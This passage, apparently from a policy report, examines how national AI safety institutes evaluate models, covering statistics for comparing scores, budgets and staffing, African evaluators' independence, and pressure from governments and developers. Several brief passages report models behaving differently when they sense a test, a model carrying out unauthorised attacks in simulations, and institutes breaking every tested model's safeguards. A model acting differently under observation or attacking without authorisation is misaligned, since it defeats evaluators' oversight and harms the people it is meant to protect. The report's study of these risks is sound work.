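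The Network also wants evaluators to record which company's servers ran the model. Two providers can offer a model under the same name but set different limits on how much text it can read, or one may store its internal numbers less precisely to save money. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, partly because of how a provider batches requests. Evaluators should compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy before running the full test.

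When a model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample of its decisions. Evaluators should also keep complete logs of the answers and the marking. Singapore's correction in 2024 depended on such logs.

The guidance covers the kind of test that institutes were already closest to agreeing on. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and assessments that only a specialist can mark. Many results that governments care about most, such as whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, come from these omitted tests. A panel could soon ask for comparable scores on automated question sets, but for now it would have to treat national results on weapons or autonomous hacking as separate studies.

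The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement in early 2026 that evaluators should report each test separately, state their uncertainty and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be. A rigid template would make reports easier to compare, but it might have no place for the unusual detail that explains a result, such as a wrongly named file.

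### What evaluators should disclose and withhold

In ISED's guidance, Canada's institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test and the situation it represents, explain the method, identify the model and its settings, give the uncertainty and other limits, and declare conflicts of interest. The explanation of the method should include the instructions given to human annotators or, if a model was the judge, the exact model and prompt. With that information, a reader of the Japanese and Kenyan results would at least know that the institutes had used the same judge.

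The uncertainty should normally be given as a confidence interval. ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for 83 right answers out of 100, the score in the Sarovian example. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with similar questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

The range depends slightly on the formula. The simplest formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the range is 76% to 90%. ISED's range matches another formula, the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Reports should name the formula too, although a difference of a point or two will rarely change a conclusion.

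A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for the chance selection of test questions, not for the effects of the prompt, a biased judge or a bad translation. In the pilot's reading test, the UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, more than 20 times the larger published margin. A reader who took those margins as the full uncertainty would have badly misjudged how the model might score under another reasonable prompt.

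ISED also advises evaluators not to publish questions and answers that would help someone build a weapon, or methods that defeat a model's safeguards. It advises them to withhold part of any ordinary test as well, so that developers cannot train models on all the answers. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the withheld ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. ISED thinks evaluators would need to withhold a large proportion of the questions for this protection to work.

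Withholding test details makes comparison harder. The institutes found Singapore's error by reading each other's code and logs, and a panel that received only the final scores could not have found it. For dangerous subjects, institutes with the necessary clearance would have to compare the details among themselves and give the panel a joint statement. The panel would know that several institutes agreed, but it would have to trust their explanation of why.

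### How measurement institutes compare their work

If a German laboratory certifies that a steel weight has a mass of one kilogram, a buyer in Brazil needs a reason to believe it. National measurement institutes provide one through the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set up in 1999. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental organisation based near Paris, describes the arrangement in *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA)* as the framework in which institutes demonstrate that their standards and certificates are equivalent.

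An institute first declares what it can measure and how accurately. It must then take part in scientific comparisons with other institutes, run an approved quality management system and submit its claims to international peer review, as BIPM explains. Claims that pass go into a public database along with the comparison results. The buyer in Brazil can look up whether the German laboratory's claimed accuracy has passed review.

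In a typical comparison, institutes measure the same object, or samples of the same material, and submit their results with stated uncertainties. A global round produces a reference value. BIPM's *CIPM MRA-G-11*, a guide to these rounds, explains that regional rounds then let more institutes link their results to the global value without changing it. BIPM's *CCM KC Report Template* includes a chart of how far each institute's result is from the reference value, with error bars for 95% confidence. If the bars reach the reference line, the institute is probably as accurate as it claims.

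AI institutes could copy the regional rounds. The Network's ten members might establish a reference result for a test on one fixed model. An institute in Ghana or Chile could then run the same test with its neighbours, and a panel could link their results to the Network's without every country having to join.

By April 2015, 98 institutes had signed the arrangement, and it covered 152 more that the signatories had designated, according to BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015). The database now holds more than 1,500 comparisons. *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page by AIST, the research organisation that includes Japan's measurement institute, lists 25,717 approved capabilities as of April 2022. That is roughly 17 for each comparison, so institutes do not run a separate comparison for everything they can measure. They test the main techniques together and rely on quality systems and peer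 review for much of the rest.

An AI version could work in the same way. Institutes could run a joint round for each main type of test, such as multiple-choice questions, conversations marked by a judge model, and agents with tools, instead of repeating every test in every country. Reviewers would then check whether an institute's other tests used the methods it had shown it could handle. The Network has held trial rounds but has no public register of approved capabilities.

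### Working out whether two scores agree

Measurement scientists often decide whether two results agree with a single number:

E = (a − b) / √(Ua² + Ub²)

Here a and b are the two results, and Ua and Ub are their 95% uncertainties. The results agree if E lies between −1 and 1, meaning the gap between them is no bigger than their combined uncertainty.

For the pilot, the answer depends on what "±" means in the published scores, which the Network's account of the exercise doesn't explain. It could be a 95% uncertainty, which can go into the formula unchanged, or one standard error, which has to be doubled first.

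| Comparison of UK and US scores | Gap in points | E if ± is a 95% uncertainty | E if ± is one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| Reading | 9.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |

The mathematics figures are almost certainly standard errors. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.61 points for a score of 94.8% on 1,319 questions and 0.51 for 96.4%, which round to the published figures of 0.6 and 0.5. E is therefore about 1.02, on the borderline between agreement and disagreement. Someone who took the figures for 95% uncertainties would have concluded that the two institutes clearly disagreed. A report that doesn't define its "±" can mislead a careful reader about whether two results agree, which is what a panel would want to know.

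The example also shows that checking whether two confidence intervals overlap isn't enough. With doubled standard errors, the UK interval runs from 93.6% to 96.0% and the US interval from 95.4% to 97.4%. They overlap, yet E is slightly above 1.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. BIPM cautions that the uncertainty of a difference between two institutes cannot always be calculated simply by combining their separate uncertainties. Here the institutes used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The UK run got about 69 questions wrong and the US run about 47. If the UK run also missed all 47 of the questions the US run missed, the US set-up did better on about 20 questions and worse on none, which would be strong evidence of a real difference. If the two runs failed on completely different questions, the borderline value of E would be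 about right. Institutes that share their logs can count how many questions both runs got wrong.

Singapore published no uncertainty, so its results can't go into the formula as they stand. Measurement institutes would not accept this omission. BIPM's *CCRI-G-03* (2023), guidance for comparisons involving ionising radiation, repeats the rule that a result is incomplete without its uncertainty and a budget showing where the uncertainty comes from. If Singapore's standard error followed the same formula as the others, E between its first mathematics score and the American one was over 3, so a routine calculation would have caught the fault. After debugging, E was below 0.2.

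A low value of E doesn't prove that a test is good. For Sarovia's 83% and its neighbour's 87%, E is about 0.4, but the two results would also have counted as agreeing if they had been nine points apart. An institute could make its results agree with almost anyone's by claiming a very large uncertainty. The measurement arrangement limits this by publishing how accurate each institute claims to be, so everyone can see when a claim is vague.

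The uncertainty budget would be the most useful thing to borrow for AI. It would list separately how much a score might change with different questions, another run, another sensible prompt, another judge or another provider. Institutes already have data for several of these. With a budget for the reading test, a panel could have seen at once that the choice of prompt mattered far more than the choice of questions.

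### Where the comparison with physical measurement weakens

Developers can change a commercial chatbot between one institute's test and the next, as happened in Sarovia, whereas a steel weight hardly changes as it travels between laboratories. The Network avoided most of this problem in its pilot by using a model that anyone can download and keep. Institutes could use such a model in regular comparison rounds, and copying wouldn't degrade it. They would still have to agree on the hardware and software that run it. Doing well in these rounds would show that an institute is competent, but it wouldn't guarantee that its later score for a commercial model was accurate.

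Tests also become less useful over time, unlike physical weights. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models. Secret questions last longer, but an institute that tests a commercial model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. As models improve, they also get almost every question right. Comparison rounds for AI would therefore need a steady supply of new questions, and a panel could follow a trend over ten years only if institutes ran the old and new tests side by side for a while.

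The most fundamental difference is that safety scores have no reference value. Mathematics problems have correct answers, but a panel cannot check a safety score of 85% against a physical quantity. It also cannot assume that the average of ten institutes' scores is correct, since the institutes may all use similar judge models with similar blind spots.

In physical measurement, a reference value isn't appropriate in some exceptional cases, and BIPM notes that institutes then report how well each pair of them agrees. AI institutes could do the same. They could also all mark one fixed set of responses, including some in several languages. Any differences would then come from the marking alone, and the institutes could discuss the disputed cases and revise their marking instructions.

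Institutes whose results agree could still all be wrong about how a model behaves in use. The Network warns that a model may behave differently when a prompt suggests that it is being tested, and Seah and colleagues saw agents write that they seemed to be in a simulation. If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, every institute will record the same reassuring score. To check for this, a panel would need evidence from outside the tests, such as incident reports and records of how the model behaves with real users.

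## Do the institutes have the staff, money and access they need?

A few national institutes can examine the most advanced AI models before release, but most countries lack the expertise to assess such models at all. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart has about $15 million to spend this year, some of it borrowed. Canada and Kenya have both worked on the Network's joint tests, but the published reports don't show either country running a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the institutions that are needed to assess AI independently "remain embryonic".

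### British and American budgets

The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by spring 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the science ministry that ran it at the time. The ministry's top official also called it the world's leading government capability of its kind. The official was assessing the ministry's own directorate, so a panel could use the staff figure without accepting the praise.

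The US centre has much less money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which uses the centre's former abbreviation, puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest, about a third, is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

Transformer also reported that the UK institute has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. If the comparison uses the $15 million figure, the UK institute has a little under $90 million a year. The think tank IFP, which wants Congress to spend more on the US centre, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the work the president's AI Action Plan assigns to it. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also told Congress that the centre could use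 more resources.

The administration asked Congress for another $16 million and 34 posts for the centre in the 2027 budget year, which began in October 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds this to a base of $11 million, for a requested total of $27 million. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the total as $28 million, probably because they included an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million. Congress had not agreed on a budget when they spoke in June.

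Less than a third of the extra money would go on pay and benefits in the first year. Much of the rest would pay for research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications. The new posts include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles mentions biology or languages, although a research scientist could be a biologist. Since NIST wants the centre to test for biological threats, the centre would probably have to borrow some expertise from other agencies.

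NIST expects the centre to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase, and four without it. The $16 million would also pay for research and for tests that the centre doesn't publish, so the four extra reports would cost less than $4 million each.

The same request would cut NIST's fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, by about a fifth. The US government would then pay for more AI tests while shrinking the laboratories with the longest experience of making measurements comparable.

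### What each input makes possible

An institute with plenty of money may still lack something a particular test requires. Even with a secure laboratory, it needs fluent Kiswahili speakers to mark answers in Kiswahili, and those speakers can't look inside a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

| Input | Tests it makes possible | What an institute can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's answers | Question sets, conversations and tasks in local languages | Read what the developer publishes |
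| Access before release | Finding dangers while the developer can still fix them first | Test the model once the public has it |
| A model's internals | Looking for hidden abilities or signs of dishonesty | Judge the model by what it writes and does |
| Computing power | Long agent tasks and many repeated attempts | Run short tests with few repeats |
| Secure facilities and cleared staff | Tests that involve weapons or secret information | Run tests based on public information |
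| Native speakers | Writing realistic tasks and checking the marking | Translate questions and let another model mark the answers |

An institute may get early access to a model without getting deep access. A developer may let it test a model weeks before release but show it only the answers an ordinary customer would see. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how the model works, so anyone can study its internals, but usually only after release. A national report that says an institute "had access" to a model should therefore say when, for how long and to what.

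The UK institute has agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT. The US centre has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the US commerce department removed details of these agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. That made it harder for outsiders to learn what the centre may examine.

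Early access seems to have been more productive for the UK institute than for the US centre. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The UK institute's larger staff may explain the difference. But developers write these documents, and they may have left out weaknesses that the US centre reported.

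Access to a model's internals matters most when its answers might be misleading. Researchers can train a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that outsiders can check such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gives trusted evaluators deeper access. A small institute could practise on an open-weight model, but it would not know whether its results also applied to a closed one.

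Computing power affects test results as well as the number of tests an institute can run. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that tests run on a small computing budget can underestimate a model's hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute wants readers to interpret any such result alongside the computing budget used. In the Network's 2025 exercise, doubling the token budget barely improved the agents' performance, perhaps because those agents were too weak to use the extra tokens.

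Suppose an institute gives an agent 100 hacking tasks and five attempts at each. The test costs $10,000 if each attempt uses $20 of computing, and $200,000 if each uses $400. Twelve of the more expensive tests would use about a sixth of the US centre's annual budget. If a poorer institute chose the cheaper test, the agent would run out of its computing budget sooner and might solve fewer tasks, which would make the same model look safer in that country's report.

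Most countries also have little computing power of their own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an institute could rent what it needs. But some companies that rent it out, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models that the institute might want to test.

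Even the US centre needs help with tests that involve secrets. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre's newest name, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities and works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. It also leads a taskforce of experts from these and other parts of government, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A country without weapons laboratories has no such experts to call on. Its institute could ask a chatbot about nerve agents but might not be able to tell a useful answer from a wrong one.

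Small institutes can be better than large ones at testing in local languages. Large institutes could hire native speakers too, but they would first have to know which local problems to look for.

### Who designs a test and who runs it

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who controls the resources that AI tests depend on. They applied a four-dimensional framework to twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three joint exercises.

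Power, the first dimension, covers control of the design and of the resources, which are computers, data, money and access to models. Whoever controls the design decides what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. A team that only adds tasks to somebody else's scoring system has less of this control.

Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place it is supposed to describe. Independence means that evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

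The researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Project | Subject | Who controlled the design? | Who controlled the resources? | African participants' independence |
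|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's multilingual exercise | Unsafe answers in ten languages | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Kenya's part in the Network's agent exercise | Fraud, phishing and impersonation | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study | Cultural bias in medical models | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study | Fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
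| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task across 64 languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three kinds of task in 17 languages | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
| Qhala critique | Flaws in a medical benchmark | African team | Ran no models | Of the critique only |
| Rwanda-led review | AI in African universities | African team | Ran no models | Of the analysis only |
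| Lelapa's InkubaLM | A small model for African languages | African team | Partly the African team | Partial |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Opinions in tweets in five languages | African team | African team | High |

Adan and colleagues found that teams that controlled the design were never more than partially independent unless they also controlled the resources. They admit that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat it as a pattern in a few cases, not a statistical result.

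The kind of model each team tested may explain some of the pattern. Sunbird and SAfriSenti, the two projects with high independence, trained or adapted models that they could run themselves. The Uhura team tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody outside those companies can run on their own computers. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the project's authors. A rich European university that tested the same models through the same service would also have depended on OpenAI, although it could have paid for access.

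The coding of free computing credits is also hard to follow. Adan and colleagues say they count such credits as partial control by the evaluator, and they do so for Lelapa, which used credits from Microsoft. But they coded the resources of AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used credits, as under outside control. Coding these as partial control would have moved both projects into Lelapa's group, but it would not have changed the main finding, because all three projects had only partial independence.

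Some of the most independent work was cheap. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, and a foundation paid for that time. The SAfriSenti team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Small institutes could probably afford similar work on local languages, but neither project is evidence that a small team can test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

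Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions became co-authors of the Barcelona study for collecting images, but the paper records no African role in designing the study or analysing the results. Expensive hardware wasn't the obstacle here either. The Spanish researchers used a single consumer graphics card, so a grant for computers would not have changed the African role.

None of the twelve projects had secure long-term resources. The companies' access programmes require researchers to apply again when their credits or project end, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. The projects also show no evidence of access to closed models before release or to the models' internals. Their results therefore came too late to influence a developer's decision to release a model. A national institute that relied on such programmes could produce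 one good report and then be unable to repeat the test on the next model.

### What the ten members of the Network did

Adan and colleagues also coded the role of each Network member in the joint exercises of November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. There are 29 records instead of 30 (ten members in three exercises) because the United States didn't take part in the last exercise. The table gives the totals and the number of authors each institute had on the report of the July exercise, which tested agents. The researchers estimated the author counts from the order of the names.

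| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for | Authors on the agent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | Didn't take part |
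| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The author counts roughly indicate how many people an institute could spare for one project, but are little guide to its total staff. Canada had nine authors, which suggests that it did not lack people. Australia had more authors than the UK, which led the hacking part of the exercise.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran models in it. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot, and wrote the marking guide and the program that calculated the scores. Members discussed the categories of harm, but Singapore's tools determined how they were applied.

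Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the agent exercise, they also built ten tasks with simulated tools, covering fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the institutes that did not lead part of that exercise, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them by its own rules, and there is no record of Kenya having a right to run them again.

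The Kenyan institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, according to Adan and colleagues. That is good evidence that it exists in practice, even though Schwab and colleagues found no law or policy document that names it. The public record doesn't show that it has its own computers for testing.

Canada is a rich country, so its record makes it harder to blame national poverty. Its staff did the translation and marking for Cantonese and Farsi and analysed the hacking results, but no report shows them running a model. In the agent exercise, by contrast, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. Members may have agreed to divide the work this way because it was quicker, and the documents don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a different role.

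Something marked "no record" may still have happened. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders and thanks the other members in general terms. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. For example, a Kenyan engineer who ran a model for a week to debug the tasks might not appear in the documents. The researchers plan to conduct interviews, which could settle such questions.

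Adan and colleagues also point out that the automatic judges in the agent exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had little control over the judges. The researchers don't claim that this caused the errors. The earlier multilingual exercise gives a reason for caution, because Japan co-led it and the judge still disagreed with people most often in Japanese. A country that helps run a test can still get a poor judge for its language, but it can more easily demand a new one.

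### Sharing staff, tools and tests

Several small countries could set up one regional institute. Suppose Sarovia and four neighbours each have 20 staff and send ten to a joint institute. It would have 50 people, and the five countries would need one secure laboratory and one computing contract instead of five of each. The ten who stayed in each country could write questions in the local language and find out how clinics and schools use AI. A developer might also take a request from five governments more seriously than one from Sarovia alone.

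The EU AI Office is already a regional body of this kind, and 27 countries share its legal right to demand information from developers. Even with that right, it hasn't become a leader in the Network's tests and designed no new parts of them. Sharing an institute can give small countries legal and bargaining power, but the governments that share it still have to hire people who can design tests.

A regional institute would also have new problems. The host country might get its own languages tested first, and five ministries might have to approve a report that embarrassed one of them. If a supplier cut off the institute's computing, all five countries would lose it. Keeping some staff and equipment in each country would reduce both these risks and the savings.

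Shared software is easier to arrange. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its program for running and scoring tests, and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A new institute that adopts Inspect can begin testing without writing its own program, and other institutes can read its records more easily. The new institute still has to pay for computing and get access to the models it tests. A few institutes should sometimes check important results with different software, in case Inspect has a fault that affects every institute using it.

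Institutes could also specialise, since none can hire experts in everything. One might take hacking and another fraud, or each could test its own languages. This already happens to some extent in the Network. But the other institutes then lose the ability to check the specialist's results. If only the UK can run an expensive hacking test, for example, a panel that receives a British result can't ask another institute to verify it.

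Adan and colleagues argue that wider participation can entrench a country's dependence on richer institutes. The country may supply its languages, tasks and staff while those institutes keep the computers and the scoring rules. The exercise then looks international, and there is less pressure to build a local institute that could run its own tests. They think more access on the same terms would not solve this, because the country would still have no say over what counts as harm.

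Kenya's records support part of this argument. They show that Kenya still depended on Singapore after its role had grown, but not that its dependence had increased. Kenyan staff also gained experience in designing tests for agents, which would be useful if their institute later acquired its own computers. Leaving Kenya out until it could run everything alone would have been worse for Kenya and for the tests, which would have lacked the Kenyan fraud tasks.

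Adan and colleagues therefore want to change the terms of joint tests. Every participant would lead the testing and scoring for at least one type of harm or task, and would have direct access to the models and computers. Participants could publish separately and keep using the material they helped build. Funding and access would last several years, so that a team could test new models as they appear.

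Kenya could lead the next test of mobile-money fraud, running the models and setting the scoring rules, while Singapore reran a sample of the tasks to check the results. Giving other institutes the lead in this way would cost more than letting Singapore or the UK run everything, and some would make mistakes at first. But comparing records could catch those mistakes, as it did with Singapore's first mathematics score.

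## How independent are the institutes?

The UK and US institutes are units of government departments, and ministers can redirect either one without new legislation. Both rely on AI developers to show them unreleased models voluntarily. The UK institute has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed developers, and it has reported a serious failure of its own. But outsiders have little way of knowing what it decided not to publish.

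The two kinds of dependence can distort different findings, so a panel would need to know about both. An institute could assess companies' models reliably but not its own government's policy, or the reverse.

### Who appoints the head, sets the budget and clears publications?

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of a ministry | Part of NIST, inside the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission |
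| Who chooses the head? | The government | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Does its own statute protect the head from dismissal? | No | No | No |
| Who decides the budget? | Ministers, within spending that Parliament approves | Congress, after a request from the administration | The Commission, within the EU budget |
| Does it have a legal right to publish against its host's wishes? | No | No | No |

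The AI Office has far more power over developers than the other two, but it is no more separate from the government it serves. Its legal right to demand information from companies does not help it criticise that government.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the UK's institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office. As vice-chair, she still advises the government's AI taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) places the taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. If the institute found the government's approach to AI unsafe, it would partly be judging advice that one of its own leaders had given.

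The institute's budget is hard to separate from the government's other plans for AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it doesn't give the institute's share. Ministers could therefore cut the institute's money and still truthfully say they were spending more on AI security. The US centre has slightly more protection because Congress can give it money that the administration didn't request, though Congress can also refuse requests.

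The clearest recent example of how publication works in the UK is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors warned Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the pace of AI development. They wrote that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they called themselves highly uncertain (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

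Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it did so the next day. Many governments would have kept such a bleak assessment private, but the warning also supported his plan to make AI safety the main subject of the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. This shows that a prime minister will publish an alarming finding when it helps his case. A letter reporting that his own AI policy had made the country less safe would be a harder test of his willingness to publish.

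### Do mandates change with political priorities?

When the UK government founded its institute, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that both AI safety and security were in scope. The institute dropped bias from its remit and changed its name in February 2025, seven months after a new party took power. The US institute got a new name and mission five months after Donald Trump's inauguration.

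The timing fits a political explanation, but two cases can't rule out others. Models were getting better at hacking during those months, which would have been a good reason for any government to do more work on security. That improvement explains less well why the UK institute stopped working on bias, since discrimination by AI systems hadn't become less of a problem.

A third case began in July 2026, when Burnham became prime minister and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. On 22 September he committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would help deliver that commitment. By the end of November Burnham's office had promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before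 the next G20 meeting.

Nobody had to force the institute into this work, and its researchers may well have wanted it. The institute writes that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. But it now prepares standards that its prime minister will promote abroad. If its tests later showed that the standards didn't work, the result would embarrass both the institute and the government.

The institute has kept testing advanced models, its main activity, through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, although its remit has been less stable. Political priorities seem to have influenced which other harms it studies much more than whether it tests powerful models.

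Germany hasn't yet settled the mandate of its planned institute, so it could still write protections for the institute's independence into law. Wählisch recommends stable funding, public research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He accepts that deciding which risks are tolerable is political, but wants the scientific results to stand whether or not they suit the responsible ministry. A statute could separate the two by letting the minister choose the institute's broad subjects every few years and the director decide what to publish about them.

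### What happens when developers stop sharing models?

The White House's September 2026 request to OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted the UK institute's early access to new models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An unnamed official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and added that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a group of US organisations.

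Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Both companies had released new models on 22 September. The public evidence of withholding is clearer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which declined to comment.

The interruption may have lasted longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which is the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of its reversal on 11 October. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the new position as permission for developers to share models early, which they are still free not to do.

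The US government had no special legal power over these companies' releases either. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities, completed in August, is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Yet Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request. A large developer's home government can pressure it in many ways, whereas the UK institute has to rely mostly on being useful to the company.

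### How could the fear of losing access change a report?

Wählisch argues that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully could endanger future cooperation. That risk could affect how an institute discloses its results, even if every score is accurate. Suppose testers find ten weaknesses in a model two weeks before its release. They could publish all ten with the model's name, tell only the company, or wait a year and publish an average for several unnamed models. Telling the company privately can be the responsible choice, because it gives engineers time to fix the weaknesses before criminals learn of them. But an institute acting only out of fear of the company would do the same, and readers couldn't tell which motive it had.

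Some of the UK institute's results have reached the public without the models' names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute had at one point tested 22 models, which it kept anonymous, but had published only two detailed evaluations. In 1.8 million attempts to make the models misbehave, it had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and it had broken every model's safeguards. A hospital choosing between two of these models could not tell from such results which was less secure.

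The AI Security Institute has since become more willing to name models. It lists separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. On 28 September, while the White House's request was still in force, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An institute that put access above everything else would probably have waited, so this is good evidence that dependence doesn't always stop the institute from publishing unfavourable findings.

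The institute could also lose research partnerships, as well as early access. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, and studied data poisoning with Anthropic. Joint research lets government scientists learn things they couldn't learn alone. But when the institute reports on one of these companies' models, it is reporting on a research partner, so each report should mention the partnership. In a study of African projects, Adan and colleagues found that free computing credits create a similar problem for smaller evaluators.

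No documented case shows the UK institute changing a result to please a developer, but such a change would seldom become public. Researchers could look for signs of it by comparing the institute's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which it can test without permission. In July 2026, for example, the institute and the US centre published an assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3. If the reports on open-weight models were regularly more critical and detailed, fear of losing access to closed models would be a plausible reason. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that closed models are usually more capable and that some details about them are more dangerous to publish.

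A simpler precaution would be a public register in which the institute recorded the date of each request for access, the developer, the kind of access the institute wanted and the answer. If the law allowed the institute to withhold an entry for security reasons, it could still publish the number of entries withheld. Readers would then have learned about Mythos 5.1 from the register instead of piecing it together from newspapers and a company announcement.

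### What did private evaluators obtain in autumn 2026?

In the same months, some private evaluators got developers to commit publicly to terms of access. Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Access | The company's control over publication |
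|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access similar to an employee's | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
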